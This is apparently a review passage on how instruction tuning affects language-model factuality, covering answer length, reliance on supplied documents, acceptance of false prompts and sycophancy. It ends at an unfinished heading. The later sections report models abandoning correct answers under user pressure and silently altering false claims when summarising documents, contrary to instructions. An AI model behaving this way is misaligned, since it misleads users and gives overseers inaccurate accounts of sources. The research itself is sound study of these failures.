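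Ghosh and colleagues asked four experts to mark phrases in the responses that were false or unhelpful. A text search found about 72% of the phrases in the tuning data, and about 89% of their tokens were shifted or marginal. The experts then read the training examples that contained the phrases and looked for one about a similar concept. They found one for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully tuned models, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

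Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but the experts inferred them by reading. Any large dataset contains many ordinary phrases, so some matches could be coincidental, and there is no comparable figure for correct phrases. In an earlier search, about 81% of all words that began with a shifted token, right or wrong, also appeared in the data. "Similar concept" can also be interpreted broadly. The experts linked a question about belief in God to one about language as humanity's greatest invention, partly because they reasoned that God invented the universe.

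Ghosh and colleagues also reworded some questions to remove the shared concept. The answer about dogs stayed the same under two rewordings. When asked who was "credited with" Superman, the model answered Chester Gould. They count this as correct, although Gould created Dick Tracy. They don't report the most direct test, which would have been to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the errors disappeared.

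A few cases are still convincing because the copied text is so specific. When a user asked for a LinkedIn profile template, the model wrote that it was co-founder and chief operating officer of Studio Roqovan. This closely matches a training example about a game designer, and it is hard to see where else the detail could have come from. The Jim Henson example is less convincing because the base model would already have learned about him in pretraining.

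Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places gives better causal evidence that similar subjects interfere with one another. But the damage hardly depended on what the new answers were, so a model can lose an old fact without copying a plausible replacement from a similar example. Similarity between subjects probably causes errors quite generally, but it is uncertain what share of those errors are copied.

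### Short targets are not always safer

If length were the main problem, models trained on short answers should make fewer false claims. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaMA 7B on three kinds of data, with 40,000 examples of each, and used GPT-4 to extract and judge the factual statements in its responses. The table shows their results averaged over five subject areas.

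| Tuning data | False statements per response | Responses with a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (FLAN) | 28.7% | 64.1% |
| Synthetic (Self-Instruct) | 27.7% | 63.0% |
| Chat (ShareGPT) | 22.9% | 61.1% |

Rates of false statements were lowest after training on conversations with ChatGPT, the kind of data that led LLaMA to write long, confident answers, and highest after training on task-specific data, which often has very short answers. Li and colleagues suggest that training on task-specific data teaches the format of a task and neglects facts. They do not report the length of the tuned models' responses, so the comparison is more about types of data than length.

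Their two measures can also disagree. If each of n statements is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a response contains at least one false statement is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each statement independently has a 10% chance of being false, a response with three statements has a 27% chance of containing at least one false statement, and a response with ten has a 65% chance. On biomedical questions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B made a smaller share of false statements than Alpaca (20.4% against 24.4%), but more of its responses contained at least one (58.7% against 53.5%). Li and colleagues attribute such differences to some models writing shorter responses with fewer facts.

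This may also explain their best result with synthetic data. They enlarged the set to 100,000 examples, then removed those that were very easy or very hard for LLaMA to predict and kept 40,000. The share of responses with a false statement fell from 63.0% to 49.5%, but the share of statements that were false fell only from 27.7% to 24.2%, possibly because the model made fewer statements. Li and colleagues also warn against overly complex instructions, yet the more complex set did slightly better than the original on both averages.

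*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) shows more clearly that shortening answers is not enough. The researchers took chat models that already wrote long answers and tuned them further on short Wikipedia passages, which they assumed to be true. The last column is the average number of claims multiplied by the average precision, so it is approximate.

| Model and subject | Tuned further? | Claims per answer | Precision | Supported claims |
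|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biographies | No | 63.1 | 29.6% | 19 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | Yes | 10.1 | 54.9% | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | No | 78.1 | 31.6% | 25 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Yes | 15.5 | 32.9% | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, plots | No | 21.1 | 47.4% | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B, plots | Yes | 9.8 | 25.8% | 3 |

Mistral's precision nearly doubled, partly because it also began to decline about a quarter of the requests. Llama 2 made a fifth as many claims about people, but its precision hardly improved, and its shorter plot summaries were much less accurate than its long ones. Short targets can still contain many facts that the model doesn't know.

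### Length in more recent models

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied response length without retraining the model. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On subjects other than people, it fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

To find the reason, they put an error into the first sentence of a biography. The rest was no less accurate, so early mistakes did not lead to more errors later. A 200-word section on a person's career was also about equally accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words of other text. Accuracy depended instead on how much GPT-4o had to write on one topic. Precision was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words each on a person's early life and career in separate responses, and 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each in one response.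 The gain was similar for other pairs of topics.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses its more reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. Imitating long answers should add errors in the same way if training has taught a model to keep writing after its reliable facts run out. But they set the answer length in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that training on long answers had any effect on GPT-4o.

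Becker and colleagues come closer to testing the targets themselves. In one of their methods, the base model, Qwen3-4B, drafts the responses, which are then filtered to remove claims that Wikipedia does not support. They made one set of targets from ordinary drafts and another from drafts that the model expanded before the filtering. On 500 biographies, the model trained on the expanded set made 3,663 supported claims with a precision of 42.3%, while the model trained on the ordinary set made 2,453 with a precision of 37.8%. On a second test, covering many kinds of subject, the expanded set led to 7,842 supported claims at 80.1% precision, compared with 6,344 at 79.2% for the ordinary set.

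Longer targets therefore do not necessarily lower precision, at least when their claims are true and come from the model itself. The older finding that long answers introduce more errors still held for GPT-4o, but the effect was modest. The Qwen results suggest that errors come less from length itself than from targets that are longer than the model's knowledge can support. Neither experiment varied target length alone in a large recent model, so the size of its effect there is still unknown.

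### Counting true claims as well as false ones

A longer answer usually contains more true claims as well as more false ones. Suppose a user asks for a description of the Eiffel Tower and gets one of these answers:

- Short: "The Eiffel Tower is an iron tower in Paris. It opened in 1889."
- Long: the same two sentences, followed by "Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the World's Fair. It is 330 metres tall and has three levels for visitors. Construction took five years and used 1.2 million rivets."

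The short answer makes three claims, all true. The long one adds six more, but the last two are false, since construction took about two years and used 2.5 million rivets. Suppose an answer gains one point for each true claim and loses c points for each false one.

| Answer | True | False | Precision | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Long | 7 | 2 | 78% | 5 | 1 |

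The short answer is better if only precision counts. A tourist who wants an overview might prefer the long one, but someone writing a plaque should not. Extra claims raise the score only if more than c/(1 + c) of them are true, the same threshold as for guessing instead of abstaining. Two thirds of the extra claims here are true, so the two answers tie when c is 2.

If the number of claims GPT-4o makes grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many true claims as a 100-word one, and between eight and nine times as many false ones. About 89% of the additional claims are true, so the longer biography is better unless a false claim does more than about eight times as much harm as a true one does good.

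The trade-off between losing true claims and avoiding false ones can be quite different for smaller models. Becker and colleagues compared ordinary tuning with a method that removes from the training targets whatever the base model cannot reliably recall. On their test of mixed subjects, the method reduced supported claims from 8,059 to 6,157 and raised precision from 76.6% to 84.2%. The model made about 1,900 fewer true claims and 1,300 fewer false ones, which is a net improvement if a false claim does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good. On biographies, the model made 2,500 fewer true claims and about 7,000 fewer false ones, partly because it refused half of the requests. That is a net improvement if the ratio of harm to good is above about 0.4.

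## How tuning data changes reliance on a supplied document

A model that cannot recall the Eiffel Tower's rivet count can still get it right if the prompt contains a document with the number. In many applications, a search program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. This helps only if the model relies on the documents, even when they contradict what it learned in pretraining. In some experiments, instruction tuning encouraged this reliance only at first, even though many tuning examples pair a document with a response based on it.

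### Measuring context reliance

If a document gives 1889 as the opening year and the model answers "1889", the year could have come from either the document or the model's weights. Researchers therefore test models with documents that contradict their parametric knowledge. Context reliance is how often a model follows the document when the two conflict.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) built three main tests in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. The first uses biographies of 500 real people in which a program has replaced names, achievements and other details with false ones. The biographies have a similar structure, so the program can replace every mention of a detail, whereas older tests often missed some and left documents that contradicted themselves. The second has 400 questions about invented world events, with passages that ChatGPT wrote with the answers in varied positions. The third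 has no document, but the instruction conflicts with something the model has memorized. For example, the model must write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", although the saying ends in "fonder".

The main score is the share of responses that contain the answer from the prompt. A separate score counts responses that contain the answer from pretraining, and a response that mentions both answers counts towards both scores.

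### Reliance rises and then falls

Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three instruction datasets (Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data. They measured context reliance repeatedly during training. When they tuned Llama 2 7B on Tulu, its reliance on the passages about invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. Its reliance on the altered sayings rose from 40% to 70% before falling. The same pattern appeared across the datasets and model families.

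Reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass. The average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving long after reliance had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only these benchmarks would have missed the decline. One of the four was SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer to every question appears word for word in a passage. Reliance still fell when Goyal and colleagues told the model in the prompt to prioritize the context over its own knowledge.

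Part of the early rise may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, rather than from relying more on the document. A base model that responds to a question with another question fails the test regardless of how it uses the passage. The later fall is harder to explain this way, because by then the model had learned to answer.

### What causes the fall

One possible cause is that the tuning data teaches the model facts that contradict the test documents. To check this, Goyal and colleagues also tested the model with documents that name the wrong capital for a country, such as Lyon for France. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. When they removed these examples, the model's reliance on the document still rose and then fell, so the model was falling back on memory even for facts that the tuning data did not cover.

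Reliance on a supplied document fell even when every tuning example included a text. Goyal and colleagues saw this when they tuned the model on only the roughly 30% of Alpaca's examples that come with a separate input text, and also when they used SQuAD, where every example has a passage containing the answer. So Alpaca's examples without an input text, many of which ask for facts from memory, probably don't fully explain the drop seen with the whole dataset.

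The effect of a training example depended on whether the model needed the document to answer. If an example asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career, a model that already knows the answer can give it without reading the overview. If the example instead supplies a table of scores and asks for the top five players, the model has to read the table. Goyal and colleagues call examples of the second kind context-critical.

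They identified such examples by hiding the document and measuring how well the model could still predict the target. When they removed the 25% of examples whose targets were easiest to predict, reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. The shorter training run can hardly explain this, since reliance had fallen even when they cut Alpaca to 30% of its size. However, filtering lowered scores on the standard benchmarks.

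The experiments on forgetting and guessing support tuning on targets that state facts the model already knows. But if the prompt also contains a document with the same facts, the model can reduce its loss on those targets without using the document.

### Why memory wins later in training

Goyal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in reliance on the document to a change in which examples have the highest loss. At first, the model does badly on examples that require the document, so these produce the largest gradients and training increases attention to the document. Once the model has learned to use documents, the loss on those examples is small, and the gradient comes increasingly from examples it could answer better from memory. These shift attention back to the subject of the question.

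A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the examples need the document and the model can answer the other half from memory. Let a be the share of attention on the document, with the rest on the subject. Each question has two possible answers, and the correct one's lead in score is

- 4a if the example needs the document, because the subject contributes nothing, and
- a + 6(1 − a) = 6 − 5a if the model knows the answer, because the subject then points to it more strongly than the document does.

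The probability of the correct answer is P = 1/(1 + e^(−lead)). Each example pulls on *a* with a strength of 1 − P times the effect of *a* on the example's lead. This pull is 4(1 − P) towards the document for an example that needs the document, and 5(1 − P) towards memory for one that doesn't.

Suppose the two sources disagree on a test question, and the document supports its answer with strength 4 while the subject supports the remembered answer with strength 6. The document's answer then leads by 4a − 6(1 − a) = 10a − 6. The table shows two large updates, each changing a by half the difference between the pulls.

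| | Attention on document | Pull towards document | Pull towards memory | Probability of following document in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| After one update | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| After two updates | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The first update raises the probability on examples that need the document from 0.69 to 0.96, but lowers it on the others from 0.99 to 0.88. The second update mostly reverses that drop, and the model stops following the document in conflicts. No training example contained a conflict, so the data favoured neither answer.

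Attention falls in the table only because the first update overshoots 0.64, the value of a at which the pulls are equal. With small updates, attention would climb to that value and stay there. Goyal and colleagues' proof is similarly limited, since it covers the first steps of training and holds for some particular learning rate.

Its other assumptions are also strong. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context token, a subject token and a token for the relation between subject and answer. The correct answer is always the context token. All subject embeddings share one direction, and all context embeddings share another at right angles to it. The model has already memorized the facts in the examples that don't need the context, and there are at least as many context-critical examples as these. Training changes only the weights that determine attention.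 The output weights and the value weights, which store the facts, stay fixed.

Goyal and colleagues separately let the value weights change and show that the model starts to memorize the answers to context-critical examples. In the toy model, this memorization could produce a gradual decline in reliance on the document without overshooting. If half of the examples that needed the document became answerable from memory, the balance would move from 0.64 to 0.51, and the probability of following the document in a conflict would fall from 0.60 to 0.29. But reliance barely fell in the filtered runs, where the model could also have memorized answers, so examples that it could already answer from memory at the start probably matter more.

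In Llama 2 7B, attention to the context rose and then fell during tuning. Goyal and colleagues treat this as consistent with their theory but not as proof of it, because later layers in a deep network can receive the document's information through other tokens.

Another experiment added examples with false documents and targets that follow them. When these amounted to 10% of Alpaca, reliance increased on the altered biographies but not on the altered sayings, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the query and key weights, which determine attention, helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or sayings.

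### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and later results are mixed. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the data for OLMo 2 and tested it throughout supervised tuning and DPO. On Goyal and colleagues' data and another set of false documents, the model kept following the context about 80% to 90% of the time.

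Tuning changed which documents the model followed. During supervised tuning, the model became more likely to use short, fluent documents that shared many words with the question. DPO reversed this in the 1B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had different preference data, DPO strengthened the preference for documents that resemble the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference pairs, since the preferred responses in the 8B model's data resembled the question more than the rejected ones did.

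*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their publicly released tuned versions. The models received false claims, each stated either in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a short passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often each model followed the false claims.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
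|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models were far less likely to accept a bare sentence but still accepted most of the passages. Because the comparison uses finished models, it cannot separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of later stages or show whether reliance peaked earlier in training.

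Tuning did not seem to remove the models' ability to use the context. Largely the same attention heads influenced whether a model relied on context or memory in each base model and its tuned version. When Pandere and colleagues suppressed just the five heads that most favoured the context, the rate at which the base models followed false sentences fell by 31 to 83 points.

### The chat template and the user's text

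Tuning can also weaken a model's use of the prompt when there is no conflict. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked eight base models from five families, and their official tuned versions, to retrieve it. Most of the tuned models made more errors than their base models when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

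Without the template, the tuned models made far fewer errors, and some did better than their base models. The tuned models could evidently still find the sentence, but the template made them less likely to. The differences were sometimes small. Llama 2 13B Chat, for instance, retrieved 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

With the template, all the models that Wang and colleagues examined put less attention on the user's text and more on the start of their own response. Artificially increasing attention to the user's text raised Llama 2 13B Chat's score to 93.8%. This recovered less than half of the loss, so attention is at most part of the explanation. The same change slightly lowered the model's score on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic.

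Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit because few tuning examples depend on what the user supplied. To estimate how many do, they ran a small tuned model over three popular datasets and measured the attention from each response to the user's text, taking the highest score among the attention heads in one middle layer. At a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

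These figures are rough. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces WizardLM's share from 34% to 6%. Attention to the user's text also includes attention to the question, and a model may attend to a document it doesn't need. Goyal and colleagues hide the document, which tests more directly whether the model needs it.

Wang and colleagues kept all the examples but added a special token to the context-dependent instructions during tuning. Users could then include the token whenever they wanted the model to rely on the supplied text. Accuracy on SQuAD rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three base models and three tuning datasets. The largest gain on the hidden-sentence test was for Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT, which rose from 34% to 70%. However, the same model's rating on a general chat benchmark fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, perhaps because the token also led the model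 to imitate the style of the few examples that had it.

### Training with and without documents

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tested the effect of documents more directly. They started with about 29,000 examples in which each document supports a particular part of the response. They tuned one copy of each base model with the documents and another without them, then tested both with documents in the prompt. The conflict test in the table uses documents that contradict common knowledge.

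| Base model | Average of 11 tests, trained without documents | Average, trained with documents | Conflict test, without | Conflict test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

This doesn't contradict Goyal and colleagues, who tracked reliance within a single training run. Lee and colleagues compared two models at the end of training, and reliance in both might have been higher earlier.

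The gain depended on masking the documents, which means leaving their words out of the training loss, as in the formula in the first section. Without masking, the loss includes a term for every word of the documents, and the model can reduce those terms by storing the documents' facts in its weights.

With each document placed just before the part of the response it supports, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.5 with masking and 55.9 without it. The average without masking was lower than the 57.7 the model reached after training without any documents. On the conflict test, it scored 72.3 with masking and 47.0 without. The results were similar with the documents in the instruction. When the test prompts contained no documents, the model trained without masking did at least as well as the one trained with masking, which supports the idea that the unmasked model had stored more of the facts.

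Lee and colleagues also made a false version of the training data, with documents and responses that contradicted common knowledge. Models trained on the false responses without the documents memorized more of the false claims and forgot more of the true ones than models trained with the documents. This is to be expected, since training has little to correct when the document states the answer, as with the year 1889 in the tower example.

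Supplying documents can therefore protect a model from the unknown claims in its training targets, if the documents support those claims. Developers may also need to remove examples whose responses are unfaithful to the documents.

### The cost when the document is missing or wrong

Lee and colleagues' models did worse on prompts without documents if they had been trained with documents. Training on an even mixture of examples with and without documents gave the best balance for a single model. Using two models, chosen by whether the prompt had a document, did slightly better, with an average of 56.7 against 55.6 for the mixture.

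In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) separated the effect of relevant documents from that of longer prompts. They tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt had eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were relevant to the subject. They then tested the models with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents. The table compares training on eight relevant documents with training on no relevant ones.

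| Qwen3 model | Change in accuracy without documents (points) | Increase in the gap between right and wrong documents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −5.4 | 42.8 |
| 1.7B | −3.6 | 25.6 |
| 4B | −5.3 | 23.3 |
| 8B | −1.7 | 23.6 |
| 14B | −6.3 | 18.0 |

After training on relevant documents, the models did better with supporting documents and worse with misleading ones. They also did worse with no documents, although the drop for the 8B model could be due to chance. The change in prompt format alone does not explain this drop, because the models trained on relevant documents scored within half a point of their no-document results when the prompt contained eight irrelevant documents.

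Because the comparison is between two tuned models, these drops may only mean that the one trained on relevant documents learned fewer new facts from the questions, not that it forgot any. Uzunoglu and colleagues favour this explanation, since a model that can find the answer in the prompt has less need to store it.

They also trained either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers alone in the three smallest models. Training only the attention layers gave accuracy 2 to 9 points higher with supporting documents but 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones. Kaplan and colleagues had found that restricting training to attention weights protects old facts. Together, the results suggest that protecting old facts this way could make a model easier to mislead with a false document, though neither study measured both effects in the same model.

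Training after supervised tuning can change reliance much more. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, used DPO to train five tuned models on pairs designed to teach them to follow the context. On questions of the same kind, the share of decided conflicts in which the models followed the document rose from 36–59% to 94–98%.

The gain was much smaller on a different conflict test, where the smallest model's score rose from 55.8% to 64.6%. That model scored 62.0% after supervised tuning on conflicts. Five versions of reinforcement learning raised its score by at most 3.6 points, but only one directly rewarded following a false document. Gupta and Gupta point out that other work has improved grounding by rewarding the use of evidence.

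### When the document should win

Nearly all of these conflict tests use false documents, so a high score means the model repeated many false claims. Researchers use false documents as a substitute for ones that are newer or more specific than the model's knowledge, because they make it easy to see whether the model followed the document or its own knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also trains mainly on false documents, so that the model won't ignore retrieved evidence. Whether a model should follow the document over its own knowledge depends on what the user wants and how reliable the document is.

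How much a model relies on a supplied document is a poor measure of how often it is right. Suppose a document gives the Eiffel Tower's current height, 330 metres, but misprints its opening year as 1898, while the model remembers 324 metres and the correct year, 1889. The model will get only the height right if it always follows the document, and only the year right if it always follows its memory.

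For a user who wants the truth and not just the document's version, the better source depends on how often each is wrong. Let d be the probability that the document is right about this kind of fact and m the probability that the model's memory is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the document is

d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)].

When a document and a model's memory disagree, the chance that the document is right depends on how reliable each one is. If the document is right 95% of the time and the memory 80% of the time, that chance is 83%, assuming their errors are independent and one of them is right, so the model should follow the document. If the memory is right 99% of the time, as it might be for a famous date, the chance is only 16%. It can therefore be correct to follow a document on one claim and not on another. *The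 Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a line of research that aims for situated faithfulness, in which a model relies on the context only when that is warranted.

Pandere and colleagues consider it reasonable that the tuned models rejected false sentences presented on their own, because nothing in the prompt supported them. The same reasoning could apply to a user's false claim. But the models accepted equally false claims when a passage supplied invented details, and Wangsajaya and colleagues found that supervised tuning made models favour fluent text. Neither result suggests that the models were estimating how likely a document was to be correct.

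Even a document unrelated to the question can affect a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews results in which, in more than 60% of cases, putting an unrelated passage before a question made six language models abandon an answer they had known. A model should ignore such a passage and answer from memory, but Uzunoglu and colleagues found this ability weaker after training with relevant documents.

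## When tuned models accept or silently alter false statements in the prompt

A false statement in the prompt can lead a model into two opposite errors. It may repeat the statement as true even though it learned the correct fact in training, or it may misreport a text because the text contradicts what it learned. The right behaviour therefore depends on the task. If a document misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1898, a model makes the first error by giving that year to a user who asks when the tower opened, and the second by writing 1889 in a summary of the document without noting the change.

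### False documents

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first error with 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a paragraph that argues for a wrong option. For each model, the study kept only the questions the model answered correctly without the paragraph, then counted how often it switched to the wrong option when given the paragraph. The paragraph came in a separate message, either from the user or from the assistant, as if the model had written it. The table gives the share of answers to Natural Questions items that switched.

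| Model | User's paragraph, base | User's paragraph, tuned | Assistant's paragraph, base | Assistant's paragraph, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

All four tuned models accepted the user's false paragraph more often than their base models did, and the same was true on the two other sets of questions. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant to the user. Consistent with this, every base model accepted the assistant's paragraph more often than the user's, while three of the four tuned models did the reverse. But only Llama 3 8B accepted the assistant's paragraph clearly less often after tuning. In the other three, tuning mostly raised acceptance regardless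 of who supplied the text.

The prompt may explain part of the increase, because it told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that has become better at following instructions will pick the false option more often for that reason alone. When Han and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's average rate fell by 69% of its earlier value, so it had apparently been following the original instruction. GPT-4o mini's rate fell by 20%, and the rates of the open models hardly changed, so those models either missed the errors or ignored the added sentence.

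The comparison has other weaknesses. The base models have no chat format, so the researchers had to invent labels for the speakers. They also tested each model on the facts it had learned, so a base model and its tuned version got somewhat different questions.

### False claims without a document

A user can also assert a wrong answer. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured this in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It mainly compares base models with finished tuned models, so "tuning" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining.

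Each question came with its true answer and a plausible wrong one. To make sure that a model knew the true answer, the researchers kept only questions that passed two tests. The model had to answer correctly in at least one of 20 free attempts, and it had to prefer the true answer when nothing in the prompt favoured either. The median question that passed the first test had 19 correct attempts out of 20. The researchers then added one of 13 statements to the prompt. Eight of these endorsed the wrong answer, and the other five only described the user or offered a reward. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer.

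| Statement added to the prompt | Switched |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| Most people believe it | 21% |
| The user believes it but is very unsure | 17% |
| No answer endorsed (five controls) | under 1% |

A switch depends on how firmly the model held its answer as well as on how far the statement moved it. De Marez and colleagues separate the two with the lead of the true answer,

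S = log P(true answer) − log P(wrong answer).

A model switches to the false answer when a false statement reduces the correct answer's lead by more than the size of that lead without the statement. For example, if a base model prefers the correct answer, 1889, to 1898 by 2, and the user's false claim reduces that lead by 3, the model switches to 1898. A tuned model that starts with a lead of 12 and loses 6 still answers 1889, although the claim moved it twice as far.

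The measured effects of tuning resemble this example. On identical items, tuned models switched 16.3% of the time and base models 23.3%. The tuned models' initial lead was larger by a median of 10.75, but the statements also moved them further, by a median of 2.67. This extra movement mostly reflects a difference in scale, because leads varied 3.9 times as widely in tuned models as in base models. After the researchers adjusted for scale, the difference in movement was indistinguishable from zero, while most of the advantage in lead remained. Tuning made the models more confident in the truth, but not detectably more resistant to pressure relative to that confidence.

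The benefit also depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, using the statement that did each model the most damage. The tuned version switched less often in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. When tuning did harm a small model, the harm tended to be larger than the gains in other models. Larger tuned models were clearly more robust than smaller ones, but the switching rate of base models showed no clear trend with size.

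These averages come from a narrow sample of only 87 different questions in the paired comparison. The seven-point benefit is reliable across questions but not across model pairs, because it becomes a deficit at some model sizes.

Han and colleagues found that tuned models accept more falsehoods, while De Marez and colleagues found that they usually accept fewer. Model size does not explain the difference, because models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are outside the range where tuning most often backfired. The prompts are a likelier reason. Han and colleagues supplied an argument and told the models to use it, whereas De Marez and colleagues added only an endorsement. Pandere and colleagues' tuned models also resisted a bare false sentence much better than a detailed passage. Tuning may help models resist bare assertions but leave them easily swayed by text that looks like evidence.

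### Objections after the model has answered

A model may abandon even a confident answer when a user directly objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, including the intermediate stages of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. When a claim came before the question, every base model deferred to it to some degree, and gave more weight to claims from a professor than to those from an unreliable source. This kind of deference therefore comes from pretraining, although later training changes its strength.

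The results were different when the user replied, after the model had answered, that the answer did not seem right. Base models largely kept their answers. Every tuned checkpoint, including those trained with supervised tuning only, gave up correct answers more often than its base model at every level of initial confidence. When the objection named an alternative, most tuned models dropped high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones, so the larger lead that De Marez and colleagues measured would offer little protection.

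Work on the models' internals also suggests two separate behaviours. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three tuned models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* and found a set of early attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model retrieves its answer. Disabling a few of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B removed most of the agreement with false opinions and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

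Researchers still disagree about where the second behaviour comes from. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which small base models gave up their answers about half the time after a simple challenge, and another in which the behaviour grew mainly during preference optimization. They suspect that much of the conflict comes from differences in measurement, since some researchers tested base models with chat templates and others used a judge model to grade free-form answers.

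*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that telling Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek not to be swayed reduced switches from correct to incorrect answers by up to 6.5 points, but some correct answers turned into expressions of uncertainty instead.

### Summaries that change what the source says

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite error, silently altering a false claim, using 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template of about 264 words, which presents a claim as the finding of a large research project. One contains a claim that models should accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contains a claim they should reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The model being tested summarized each document in one sentence, and a judge model, Qwen 2.5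 32B, checked whether the summary reported the claim unchanged. A summary still counted as faithful if it included a separate note saying that the claim was wrong.

The main measure is

gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%).

A gap of zero means that a model reports documents equally faithfully whether or not their claims are accepted. All 22 models had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. They could clearly do the task, since each faithfully summarized at least 94% of the documents with accepted claims. In one failure, a document stated that nuclear radiation kills immediately at any dose, and GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence "refuting" this. The prompt had explicitly told it to report only what the document stated.

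Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each training stage in four open models. The last stage is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

| Model | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

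DPO widened the gap in every model, and reinforcement learning never closed it. The errors also became harder to notice. On dangerous or prejudiced claims and pseudoscience, Tulu 3 70B silently reversed 6.2% of the documents after supervised tuning and 46.9% after DPO. DPO mainly replaced faithful summaries with reversed ones. Hedged summaries rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges that would have alerted a reader.

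### The proposed cause

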